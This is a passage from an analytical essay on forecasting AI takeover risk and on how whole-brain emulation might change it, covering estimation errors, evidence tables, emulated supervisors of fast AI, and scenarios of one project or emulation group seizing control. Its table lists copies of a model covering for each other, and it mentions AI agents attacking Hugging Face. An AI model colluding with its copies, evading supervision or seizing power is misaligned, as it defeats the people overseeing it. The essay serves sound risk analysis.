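Forecasts about AI's consequences have also been more accurate than forecasts about its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So the record counts more against the superforecasters' 8% estimate for a tripling of progress than against their doubts about its effects on the world.

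Todd's comparison does not test the chances of dominance or loss of control. Six of the grid's seven inputs are conditional, and nobody can score a conditional forecast unless the condition comes true. AI may not be able to help much with such forecasts yet. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

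### Four errors and how to spot them

A forecaster can easily count one argument twice. Suppose she comes to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion and halves the chance of a fast takeoff. She then reasons that no company could get far ahead without an explosion, so she also halves the chance that one system would dominate if takeoff is fast. That second probability already assumes a fast takeoff, so her doubt about an explosion shouldn't change it. Her estimate for sudden takeover by one system falls to 1.6% when it should be 3.2%.

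Evidence can also overlap, as it does in Cotra's tenfold estimate and METR's doubling, which both draw on what has happened inside Anthropic. If that shared evidence doubles the odds of a fast takeoff, a probability of 40% becomes 57%, but a forecaster who counts it twice will reach 73%. One test for overlap is whether the second argument would still hold if the first were wrong. The starting probability of roughly 10% from history fails this test as an independent check on the grid, because the grid's figures for dominance already reflect that history.

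The same problem affects safeguards. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: the science proves too hard, people ban the research, powerful AI has harmless goals, or people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity needs only one of them to work. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if the failures are independent, but 50% if whatever defeats one defeats the rest.

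Another error is to treat a conditional probability as an overall one. A headline could report the 2026 survey's 10% figure, which assumes rapid progress, as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe". With a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress (again made up), the overall figure would be about 4%. The same mistake would be worse with the survey by Clarke and colleagues, because its 10% to 12.5% for a single hostile AI assumes that a catastrophe has already happened. If there is a 20% chance of such a catastrophe, the chance of that scenario is at most 2.5%. The error often shows when someone's figures for different scenarios add up to more than their own estimate of the total risk.

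Vivid scenarios tend to seem more likely than they are. Each detail in the story of Sable, the AI that escapes from its developer, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. A forecaster who gives one detailed story a higher probability than "AI takes over by some route" has made an error. Clarke and colleagues point out that the single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although respondents thought it no more likely. "Anything else" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios people had in mind under that heading had never appeared in public. People can also wrongly dismiss a scenario because it resembles a film.

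Even when the dangers are ranked correctly, choosing what to work on requires estimating how much each project would reduce the risk. Suppose one project would cut the risk of a sudden takeover by one system by a tenth, and an equally expensive one would cut the risk of gradual loss to many systems by a fiftieth. The first removes 0.64 percentage points of risk and the second 0.16, even though the second addresses the more likely danger. A reader of the 2021 survey used its probabilities to calculate that improving cooperation was half as valuable as work on the hardest alignment problems. One of the survey's authors replied that a single field of work can affect several scenarios, since better cooperation could make both war and misaligned AI less likely, and that comparing specific plans would be more useful.

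### Observations that should change the numbers

An observation should change an input estimate only if it is more likely under one answer than under another. In METR's pilot, both groups agreed that they would learn little from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected it. They would learn more from success on month-long projects, and the superforecasters raised their estimate from 8% to 18% when considering that prospect.

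| Observation | Input it bears on | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people on open-ended, month-long research projects | Fast takeoff | Up |
| With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last | Fast takeoff | Down |
| The time between one generation of AI researchers and the next falls from months to weeks | Fast takeoff | Up |
| Rivals spend a year failing to match what a leader's internal model can do | One dominant system | Up |
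| Open-weight models come within weeks of the best closed ones | One dominant system | Down |
| A government merges its country's AI companies into one secret project | One dominant system | Up |
| Copies of one model that serve different customers cover for each other | One dominant system, and loss of control to it | Up |
| Regulators close a large automated company without causing shortages | Loss of control to many systems | Down |
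| Staff get worse each year at taking over from their AI | Loss of control to many systems | Up |

The second row is probably the most valuable to measure, because the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in Tadepalli's simulations, more than all the other inputs combined. The third row tracks what Ord calls the generation time.

Government restrictions could make a sudden takeover by one system more or less likely. The experts and superforecasters in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A restriction that also stopped companies from training stronger models would make a fast takeoff less likely. If it covered only public release, the leading company could keep using its best model for research while rivals couldn't study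 it, which would make dominance by one system more likely.

A serious accident could also move the estimates in either direction. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Some forecasters expected warning events like this to lead to protective rules before anything much worse happened. All four probabilities of losing control should fall if governments respond that way, and rise if governments can see what went wrong and still do nothing.

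## How whole-brain emulation would change the risks

Whole-brain emulation could change most of the grid's inputs. Emulated people might do safety research or supervise AI, but the work of creating them might also help AI developers, and emulations might seize power themselves. The benefits mostly depend on emulations arriving before AI far surpasses people. As of late 2026, that looks unlikely, because AI already does a good part of its developers' research, while the largest brain map so far, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), is of a male fruit fly. Emulation could still come first if governments held back AI for decades, or if people used a limited AI to develop emulation before building a stronger AI.

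### Safety research by emulated people

*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Anna Salamon based on joint work with Carl Shulman, makes the main case for emulation as a route to safer AI. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An emulation of a particular person would start with that person's goals, and people understand human minds far better than they understand AI. People could therefore prepare rules and institutions for emulations before the first one runs.

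Emulations could also do a lot of research in a short time. Salamon says the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead had emulations that thought a thousand times as fast as people, it would have four thousand years of thinking time to make AI safe.

Leads in AI are now much shorter than four years, and faster thinking doesn't speed up all research. A three-month lead at a thousandfold speed gives 250 years of thinking, but if a tenth of the work is waiting for AI training runs, the project completes only about two and a half years' worth of work. The extra time helps only if the leading project uses it for safety, and the emulations could instead spend it building more powerful AI. Salamon accepts that a world with emulations is not stable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design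 it faster.

Salamon's abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer start for AGI. The workshop was part of the Singularity Summit, so its participants were not a random sample.

Human motives would also not guarantee that emulations behave well. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* points out that people can be selfish and cruel, and that their motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. Eth (2017) is more hopeful in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, that brains tolerate small errors, and that a public debate about whom to emulate would probably favor ethical people.

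Employers might choose differently, though. Eth expects the market to favor the most profitable emulations once they are cheaper than human workers. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicts that these emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and probably better at preparing for disasters. These traits would help with AI safety, but the economy would also be far more competitive, so companies might treat safety precautions as a luxury.

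A copy could also work without being accurate enough to trust. If engineers don't understand the slow chemical changes behind memory and learning, and use machine learning to fill the gap, the copy might behave like the original person for thirty seconds and then gradually become something else. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organizations that work on existential risk, raised a similar worry at a 2019 workshop summarized in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019). He imagined highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and asked what would happen if giving up part of their humanity brought some other advantage.

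Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers a possible solution to this problem. Engineers can run the same copy repeatedly under different tests, which they can't do with a human employee. But if emulations are conscious, this means creating and deleting large numbers of people, and Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent it.

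Fast safety research would help most if a sudden takeover by one system is likely, because the work then has to be finished before the first such system exists. It would help less against a gradual loss of control, because even a perfect theory of AI alignment wouldn't give a government a new reason to listen to its citizens. If emulations did the citizens' jobs, the government would need those citizens even less.

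### Supervisors that can keep up

In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?*, Hanson considers what to do if nobody can prove in advance that an AI is controllable. Someone then has to control it while it runs, which is easier if the supervisors are numerous and fast compared with the AI, as emulations could be.

If an AI works a thousand times as fast as a person, a human supervisor who checks on it every hour will find that it has done about six months' worth of a person's full-time work since the last check. An emulation running at the same speed could follow every step as it happened.

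But emulated supervisors would need chips too. Eth notes that an emulation would presumably need more computing than brain-inspired AI, because it has to simulate many details of how a brain works. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of an emulation's work takes a hundred times as much computing as an hour of the AI's, and a company gives 10% of its chips to supervisors and the rest to the AI. The AI then does 900 hours of work for every hour of supervision. The supervisors could check samples, or watch closely whenever the AI did something risky, but they couldn't follow everything.

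At the 2019 workshop, Tallinn doubted that emulation would let people keep up with AI, and compared it to trying to keep horses competitive with cars. Even a fast emulation supervising an AI can follow each step of its plan and still miss the plan's purpose if no human could have thought of it. Supervision by emulations would therefore work best while AI is near human level.

Hanson gives this benefit little weight because he thinks a sudden takeover by a single machine is unlikely. But the benefit may be greater if takeoff is slow. In the earlier taxation example, emulated auditors might be able to follow the AI companies' trades, which would let a government keep human judgment in a job it would otherwise give to AI. In a takeoff of a few weeks, supervision would help only if large numbers of trained emulations were already at work when the takeoff began.

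### Brain-inspired AI before emulation

The most common argument against emulation research is that it would produce brain-inspired AI first. According to Eth, Bostrom considers this the least safe of three routes to human-level AI. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to give the right goals. It would also lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation would inherit from the person it copies.

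Eth draws the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety first falls as AI becomes more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to include human values. On this view, a project that gets most of the way to an emulation and then stops leaves us less safe than if it had never started.

Critics of emulation research think that projects will usually stop short of emulating a whole brain. Some parts of the brain are much harder to study than others. Electrical signals last milliseconds and are relatively easy to record, whereas changes in cell shape and gene activity can take hours or days. Researchers will learn to copy the easier parts first, and some of those may be enough to make an AI more capable without making it more humane. AI developers have far more money and staff than emulation researchers do for turning such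 discoveries into products.

A project could try to avoid this by working in secret, but it would have to hide a huge scientific effort for many years. It could also try to copy brains without understanding them. In practice it would still need to test models of single neurons and small circuits, and the tools for copying a whole brain would copy a useful piece of one sooner. Leaving out the slow changes that produce learning would keep that knowledge from AI developers, but a mind that can't form new memories or concepts would be of little use for safety research.

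Emulation research has long appealed to people partly because its results could also advance AI. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap, lists AI among the fields in which partial results would be useful. A well-funded startup, Flourish, now has a use for such results. It wants to build brain-inspired models that need much less power than language models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes the company's long-term bet that neuroscientists and AI researchers can together find the basic procedure behind human intelligence.

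Sandberg and Randal Koene, who chairs a foundation that promotes emulation, were more reassuring at the 2019 workshop. Wiley reports that they thought emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, because it could depend on reproducing what individual neurons do without explaining how their combined activity produces intelligence. Hanson takes a similar view in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where he says that an emulation requires only a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

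But AI developers may not need to understand the brain either. Engineers could train a neural network to imitate recordings of brain activity, much as they train language models to imitate text, and the network might pick up useful abilities that nobody can explain. Researchers would have to scan many partial brains before a complete one, and those recordings would exist years before the first emulation. Koene and Sandberg's reply is good evidence that emulation research need not produce a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show that the data would be useless to AI developers.

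Even critics of emulation research concede that little seems to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. They say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet got very far. That may be true, but their argument then rests on a forecast about future discoveries, with hardly any past cases to test it on.

Spillover can outweigh the benefits even if each partial result does only modest harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a research program has a 5% chance of producing emulations before superhuman AI and a 50% chance of stopping partway with results that AI developers can use. If success would cut the chance of an AI takeover by ten percentage points, the program's expected benefit is half a percentage point. The program does more harm than good if partial results raise the chance of takeover by more than one point. But those results may make little difference if AI is about to surpass people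 without help from neuroscience.

An earlier breakthrough might even make AI safer in some circumstances. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg describes an argument from a talk he gave with Shulman. If a lack of good ideas is the main obstacle to AI, unused computing power builds up until someone has them, and AI then arrives abruptly because developers can immediately run many copies. Insights from emulation could bring AI forward to a time when there is less spare computing power. But the argument assumed a long period of slow progress in AI software, which has not happened.

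Spillover is most worrying for people who expect a sudden takeover by one system. The need for enormous data centers now keeps small projects from pulling ahead, but a secret insight from the brain could remove that obstacle. SiliconANGLE reports Flourish's claim that a server graphics card uses about thirty times as much energy as the brain to process information. If one company closed that gap, it could run roughly thirty times as many copies of its AI on the same electricity. If rivals quickly learned the same method, the method would instead speed up the automation of work that leads to a gradual loss of control.

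### Two dangerous transitions

Even if emulation came first and went well, AI would probably follow. Eth attributes to Bostrom the argument that AI built from scratch will ultimately be more powerful than emulations, because the design of the human brain limits what emulations can become. People would therefore face two dangerous transitions, one when emulations arrived and another when more powerful AI did. If AI came first, they would face only the transition to AI.

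Eth replies that emulations could make the arrival of AI much safer. They would have to make it safe enough to offset the risk from emulations themselves. If e is the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and a is the chance of disaster when AI arrives later, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − e)(1 − a). The table uses the previous section's made-up totals for AI takeover and gives the highest value of a at which having emulations first would be no more dangerous than having AI first.

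| Risk if AI comes first | Highest a if e is 10% | Highest a if e is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 23.2% (original inputs) | 14.7% | 4.0% |
| 95% (Yudkowsky-like reader) | 94.4% | 93.8% |

With the original inputs, emulations would have to cut the danger from AI by more than a third if emulation itself carries a 10% risk, and by more than four fifths if it carries a 20% risk. The Yudkowsky-like reader needs hardly any reduction, because someone who expects AI to end in disaster loses little by facing another risk first. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book, lists three reasons to favor emulation: pessimism about controlling AI, less worry about a second transition, and less worry about multipolar outcomes.

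The calculation treats both kinds of disaster as equally bad, which they may not be. Emulations whose values had partly changed might still share some human values, so their rule could be better than extinction. But they would also have inherited the human capacity for malice, so their rule could conceivably be worse.

The gap between the arrival of emulation and the arrival of superhuman AI determines how much emulations could do before that AI exists. If AI followed ten months after emulation, emulations running at a thousand times human speed would have about 830 years of thinking time. But in a 2008 exchange with Hanson, Shulman argued that the gap could be much shorter. He asked whether researchers who could study for a century in eight hours, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed, would need more than a month to build superhuman AI.

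Those million copies would need as much computing power as a billion emulations at ordinary speed, so they could not run until people had built or freed up enough chips. The length of the gap depends on how much spare computing power exists when emulation first works, which in turn depends on which of its component technologies matures last.

An extra transition, to whole-brain emulation, could be worth the risk if superhuman AI would otherwise arrive suddenly, because emulated people could first do a few centuries of preparation. If AI would develop slowly anyway, people would already have years to prepare, and much of emulation's effect would be to add risk.

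### Whether the first emulation project could take over

In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), Hanson describes how the first emulations might reach the market. The leading project copies a human worker, then looks for cheaper ways to run the copy. Early savings are large, but most later ones come from many small improvements. Once a copy costs much less than a skilled worker's wages, the project starts selling copies because the revenue is too large to pass up. By then competitors have learned many of its methods. Its owners might make trillions of dollars, but they don't get far enough ahead to rule the world.

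Shulman replied with a scenario in which a national government runs the project. It controls a large share of the world's computers and copies only people who are intelligent, skilled and loyal. It tests the copies exhaustively and regularly restores them from old backups so that their loyalties don't change. Some emulations take charge of military robots and monitor the human population. Others do the equivalent of billions of working years of research, and the government extends its control over the whole planet.

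In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a post from the same month, Shulman explains why the leader might pull ahead so quickly. He lets s stand for the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation, h for the project's hardware, and e for the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The stock of research then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

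As the stock of research s grows, the software improves and e rises, so the same hardware runs more researchers. If e rises in proportion to s, s doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles once a year, a government could cut the doubling time to about five weeks by giving the project ten times as much hardware. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last, however much hardware the project started with.

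Hanson objected that a company good at making emulations wouldn't necessarily be good at finding cheaper ways to make them. A company that used its emulations for research would also give up the income from renting them out, and anyone else with money could pay for research too. The economist James Miller added that investors would fund a promising rival. Shulman answered that as long as only one project knew how to make affordable emulations, it would get far more research per dollar than anyone else.

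Shulman seems right on this point while the design stays secret, since rivals can't buy emulations that nobody will sell. His prediction about governments is less convincing. He very much doubted that a US or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project in private hands, yet in late 2026 AI companies with strong internal models remain private. Those companies sell some models and keep stronger ones for themselves, which is between what Hanson and Shulman expected.

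One project might be able to take over using emulations whose intelligence is within the human range. Eth thinks the first emulations are unlikely to take over, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has managed it. That comparison is weaker if an emulation could make a million loyal copies of itself overnight, which no person can do.

A takeover that emulations carried out on their government's orders would be a human coup. If the emulations instead overthrew that government and ruled against the wishes of everyone else, most biological people would probably see little difference between their rule and an AI's.

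Emulations could also displace people without seizing anything. This danger is greatest in a multipolar world, where no single owner can limit the number of copies. Companies would make copies until wages fell to the cost of running one, which could be far less than a person needs to live on. Biological people would then depend on their property. Yudkowsky doubted that emulations would put up with being bought and sold by slower, less intelligent people for more than a week, which at a thousandfold speed would feel like nineteen years. Hanson replied that the poor don't usually exterminate the rich, but Shulman noted that most genocides of the past century had involved robbing and killing a relatively prosperous minority.

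### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Hanson doubted Shulman's scenario mainly because he expected copies to fall out with each other, as twins and political factions do. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favor copies that stay united. A "superorganism" here is a group of related emulations that are willing to be deleted to further the group's aims.

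Such a group could save one copy at its most alert, start a fresh duplicate for each short task, and delete the duplicate when the task was done. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity several times. Emulations that wanted to go on living would refuse to work this way. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computing, they would lose their jobs to emulations that agreed to it.

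Some humans already show something like the necessary attitude. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers from leading departments accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Soldiers also sometimes give their lives for a cause. But agreeing with a thought experiment is much easier than agreeing to be deleted every hour, and the survey question doesn't cover sacrificing oneself for a copy that already exists.

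Regular deletion would also keep the group's values stable, because no copy would live long enough to develop different ones. The group would therefore count as one system. Such a superorganism of copies might also make war more likely. Suppose a country can destroy its rival but expects to lose 90% of its own population. Ordinary citizens would face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost members as soon as it had new hardware, so it might be more willing to attack.

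The same loyalty could help rivals keep the peace. Two countries could form joint inspection teams from copies each had chosen, give the teams full access, and regularly restore them from backups so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, including one with terrible values, but would reduce the risks of unrestrained competition. Without such coordination, emulations might have to keep accepting risky changes to their minds to stay in business, until nothing people valued was left.

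### Selecting emulations for intelligence

Emulations might also change until they are no longer human. The brain is far too complex for engineers to redesign easily, but they could make random changes to many copies, keep the ones that score best on intelligence tests, and repeat the process without needing to know why a change worked.

Most changes to an emulated brain would do damage, and some that raised intelligence would also alter values. Early scanning would probably destroy the original brain, so the first volunteers would tend to be people willing to take unusual risks. Those who agreed to experiments on their own copies would also have to be comfortable with creating many mentally ill copies.

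Selection would at least seem slow to the emulations, because a good test of intelligence gives each copy time to attempt difficult problems. If testing each generation took a subjective year, emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would finish one generation in under nine hours and a hundred in about five weeks. Other emulations running at the same speed would experience a century in which to notice a problem. The emulations could also stop early, at minds slightly smarter than humans, and let those minds work on safe AI.

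Stopping selection early requires everyone with the technology to agree. A single careful owner or a strict regulator could stop it, but among many competitors the least cautious would probably continue longest. Selection is therefore more dangerous when many groups have emulations, even though it could produce a single system that suddenly surpasses them all.

### Stolen computers and conflict

A brain emulation runs on computers, and more computing power allows more copies of it to run. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the risks depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing power, but more likely to destabilize relations between states if that power is easy to steal.

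Theft could make a sudden takeover easier and a multipolar world less stable. A single group of emulations could grow within days by taking over other people's computers, without having to earn money or build chips. In a world of many rivals, each government would have to worry that an enemy could steal copies of its best emulated scientists or take over its data centers to run an army, and it might attack first to prevent this.

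Security also affects whether researchers should share their work. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer if the computers running it can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively expected security to be achievable, so they favored open research. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 is a reason to be less confident that it is achievable, since emulations would run on the same kinds of computers and could be at least as good at breaking into them.

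## Deciding which parts of brain-emulation research to speed or slow

Funders and researchers can speed up some of the technologies that brain emulation needs and slow down others, so they don't have to support or oppose emulation as a whole. Hanson's *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* lists seven considerations for this choice, only two of which depend on how likely a sudden takeover by one AI is.

### Hanson's seven considerations

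| Consideration | For hurrying | For delaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lives of emulations | There would be vast numbers of them, with lives worth living | They would earn only enough to survive |
| 2. Public debate | Serious debate may not start until people see real projects | People need more time to think |
| 3. Resilience | Emulations would make the world richer sooner, and would survive biological disasters | |
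| 4. A dangerous transition | Scanning and cell models should be ready early | Cheap computing should come last |
| 5. Sudden takeover by one AI | | Researchers need time to learn how to prove that an AI is controllable |
| 6. Supervising AI | If such proof is impossible, many fast emulations could supervise AI as it runs | |
| 7. The great filter | It raises the risk of disasters that leave the universe empty, but hardly raises the risk from AI | |

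Hanson is confident that emulations would have lives worth living. One reader objected that the era of humanlike emulations might last only a few years and stay within the Solar System, so it would matter little to someone who counts all future welfare. On the second consideration, Hanson sees little benefit in either delay or early publicity.

He thinks the fourth consideration is the strongest, followed by the third. Richer civilizations probably survive most disasters better, and a virus that kills people can't infect an emulation. But emulations would at first depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so a bad enough pandemic could stop them too. Advanced AI would also bring much of the same wealth, which weakens the third consideration if AI arrives first anyway.

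Hanson later added two points from readers' comments. Emulations would speed up competition and change, which is a reason to delay them if the world might soon organize to regulate both. Emulation might also let people avoid death, unless copying a brain simply kills the person.

### Why fear of a sudden takeover can favor either side

The fifth and sixth considerations reflect the same fear but support opposite advice. If researchers could eventually prove that an AI is controllable before they switch it on, they need time to do so, and any work that speeds up AI, including emulation, should wait. If no such proof can be found, the world will need emulated supervisors as soon as possible.

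This example uses made-up risk reductions for a world heading for a fast takeoff with one dominant system. Delay would cut the risk there by ten percentage points if proof is achievable, and hurrying would cut it by ten points if it isn't. A forecaster who gives proof a 30% chance should favor hurrying, which would cut the risk by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points more than delay. The original grid gives such a world a 16% chance, so the overall advantage of hurrying is 0.64 points. Doubling the 16% to 32% would double that advantage to 1.28 points, but the forecaster should still favor hurrying. With a 70% chance of proof, the same calculation favors delay.

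A higher chance of sudden takeover can still shift the overall conclusion from hurrying to delaying, because the benefits of resilience and a smooth transition don't grow with that chance. Suppose those benefits make hurrying worth 0.5 points. A forecaster who gives proof a 70% chance should still favor hurrying if the chance of a fast takeoff with one dominant system is 1%, since delay is then worth only 0.04 points. If that chance is 16%, delay is worth 0.64 points, so the forecaster should favor delay.

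Hanson's view is close to the 1% case. He thinks a single machine is unlikely to take over suddenly, and the great filter gives him no reason to think otherwise, since an expanding AI wouldn't explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. For him, which research to speed or slow therefore depends on resilience and a smooth transition, whatever the chance of proof.

### Why the order of the three technologies matters

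*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) lists three requirements for brain emulation: many fast, parallel computers; a way to scan a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a model of each type of brain cell that predicts how incoming signals change the cell's output and internal state.

Hanson thinks the transition would be least disruptive if computing power matured last, and most disruptive if cell models did. If scans and cell models are ready first, early emulations will be slow and expensive. Anyone can follow the price of computing and estimate when emulations will become cheap, so several projects can prepare. If cell models come last, the first group with a working model can immediately run huge numbers of emulations on existing computers. That hardware would also speed up the group's own research, as in Shulman's model of the first emulation project.

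*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on emulation as a safety strategy, estimates that one emulation running at about human speed would need roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million by the end of 2026. A project with 1% of them could run 20 emulations. If cell models took until 2048, and the stock of chips doubled every two years until then (a made-up rate), a project with the same share could run about 41,000.

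Slow progress toward emulation could still lead to a race, though. In a post that followed *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, James Miller imagined a group that rents $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours to run one emulation, perhaps at a tenth of human speed. People would then expect cheap emulations within their lifetimes. Miller suspected that governments would spend trillions to get them first and would take chances with safety to win. Hanson replied that there need not be a race. Years of warning would give both regulators and armies time to prepare, so having computing mature last protects better against surprise than against conflict.

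Hanson favors speeding up cell modeling the most and scanning to a lesser degree, and he weakly favors delaying computing. On this view, computing advances that outpace cell models are bad, even though they bring emulation closer.

The main objection is that good cell models would also be useful to developers of brain-inspired AI. Sandberg's argument that AI arrives less abruptly when there is less spare computing power is a partial reply, but AI that arrives gradually isn't necessarily easier to control. Emulation researchers also can't delay progress in computing now that AI companies are buying millions of chips.

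### Worms, flies and missing data

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* (2025) reports that in ten years OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, had made no substantial progress toward a truly scientific simulation of its whole brain, because there was too little data. David Dalrymple, who worked on a parallel project, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

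A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how each cell responds to its inputs or how the connections change with learning. To find that out, researchers need recordings from living brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain. They last from minutes to hours, and most sample too slowly to catch every signal. Physical limits will probably prevent such recordings of whole mammal brains for the foreseeable future.

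Scanning has improved much faster. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons cites a 2023 report which estimated that human proofreading for a map of the mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole map would take up to 17 years. Schons, who led the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, now thinks the whole map could be made in about five years for $100 million. Chemists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that fine detail is visible under an ordinary light microscope. Protein labels can give each neuron its own color, and new software cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

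Even so, the largest finished map is of a fruit fly. The largest human sample that researchers have mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain, and they have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Computing power is closer to what emulation needs. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real speed. However, according to Schons, the researchers had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has. Models of how cells respond and learn are therefore the furthest behind of the three technologies, and Hanson considered it most dangerous for those models to come last.

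### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself, and eats. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, says the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fly. Millions of people saw the claim. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* quotes Eon's stated mission, which is brain emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence".

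Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. Eon combined an existing model of about 140,000 neurons, based on a real fly's wiring, with an existing model of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in the matching sensory neurons and calculates how the brain responds. The activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body then determines what the body does next.

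A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. Separate programs trained to imitate real flies work out the detailed movements. The simulated eyes have little effect on behavior. The model also largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Lifelike movement in a simulated body is poor evidence that the brain model controlling it is accurate. *The digital sphinx* connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the link between them to produce a fly's walking movements. If training can make a worm's nervous system move a fly's body this way, a simulated fly's walking doesn't prove that the wiring behind it works as it does in nature. One reviewer described the paper's main purpose as dispelling the "grandiose claims" about Eon's work.

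Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches what a system does, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes. By that definition, an AI that learns to predict the activity of neurons is a simulation, even if its predictions are excellent. Researchers have built such a model of the mouse visual cortex. A reader's comment on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) describes its use on a cubic millimeter of brain in which the researchers had recorded more than 70,000 neurons.

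The fly video was also a small test of Hanson's second consideration. A visible project did start a public discussion, but it began with a false claim that experts had to correct. Carboncopies wants researchers to agree on what would count as success for each kind of emulation, which would make similar claims easier to check.

### Whether emulation could still come first

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish could arrive in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These estimates are optimistic, and Schons acknowledges that a human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also estimates that a human brain simulation will take a few decades.

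AI that can lead research is much closer than human brain emulation. Todd's extrapolation has AI leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Even if that is ten years too early, AI would reach that point about a decade before Schons's optimistic date for human emulation.

The first human emulation would probably also be generic. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the result wouldn't have a particular person's memories and personality. The safety argument for emulation depends on choosing someone trustworthy to copy, and a composite of many brains has no record of past behavior to judge it by.

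*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with help from superintelligent AI, emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and because scanning destroys the brain, a careful team would first test the whole process on mice. Emulations would therefore arrive after the AI they were meant to supervise.

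The same memo estimates that early emulations would run at no more than about five times human speed and cost around $40,000 an hour each. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed they could run up to ten million times faster than humans, with cost rising in proportion to speed. The memo's limit comes from how quickly today's chips can exchange data, so better hardware could raise it. Until it does, emulations can't reach the thousandfold speeds assumed in most arguments for emulation, including arguments that they could do centuries of safety research in a few months.

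A reader of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work itself. The memo answers that language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and that researchers can ask living people.

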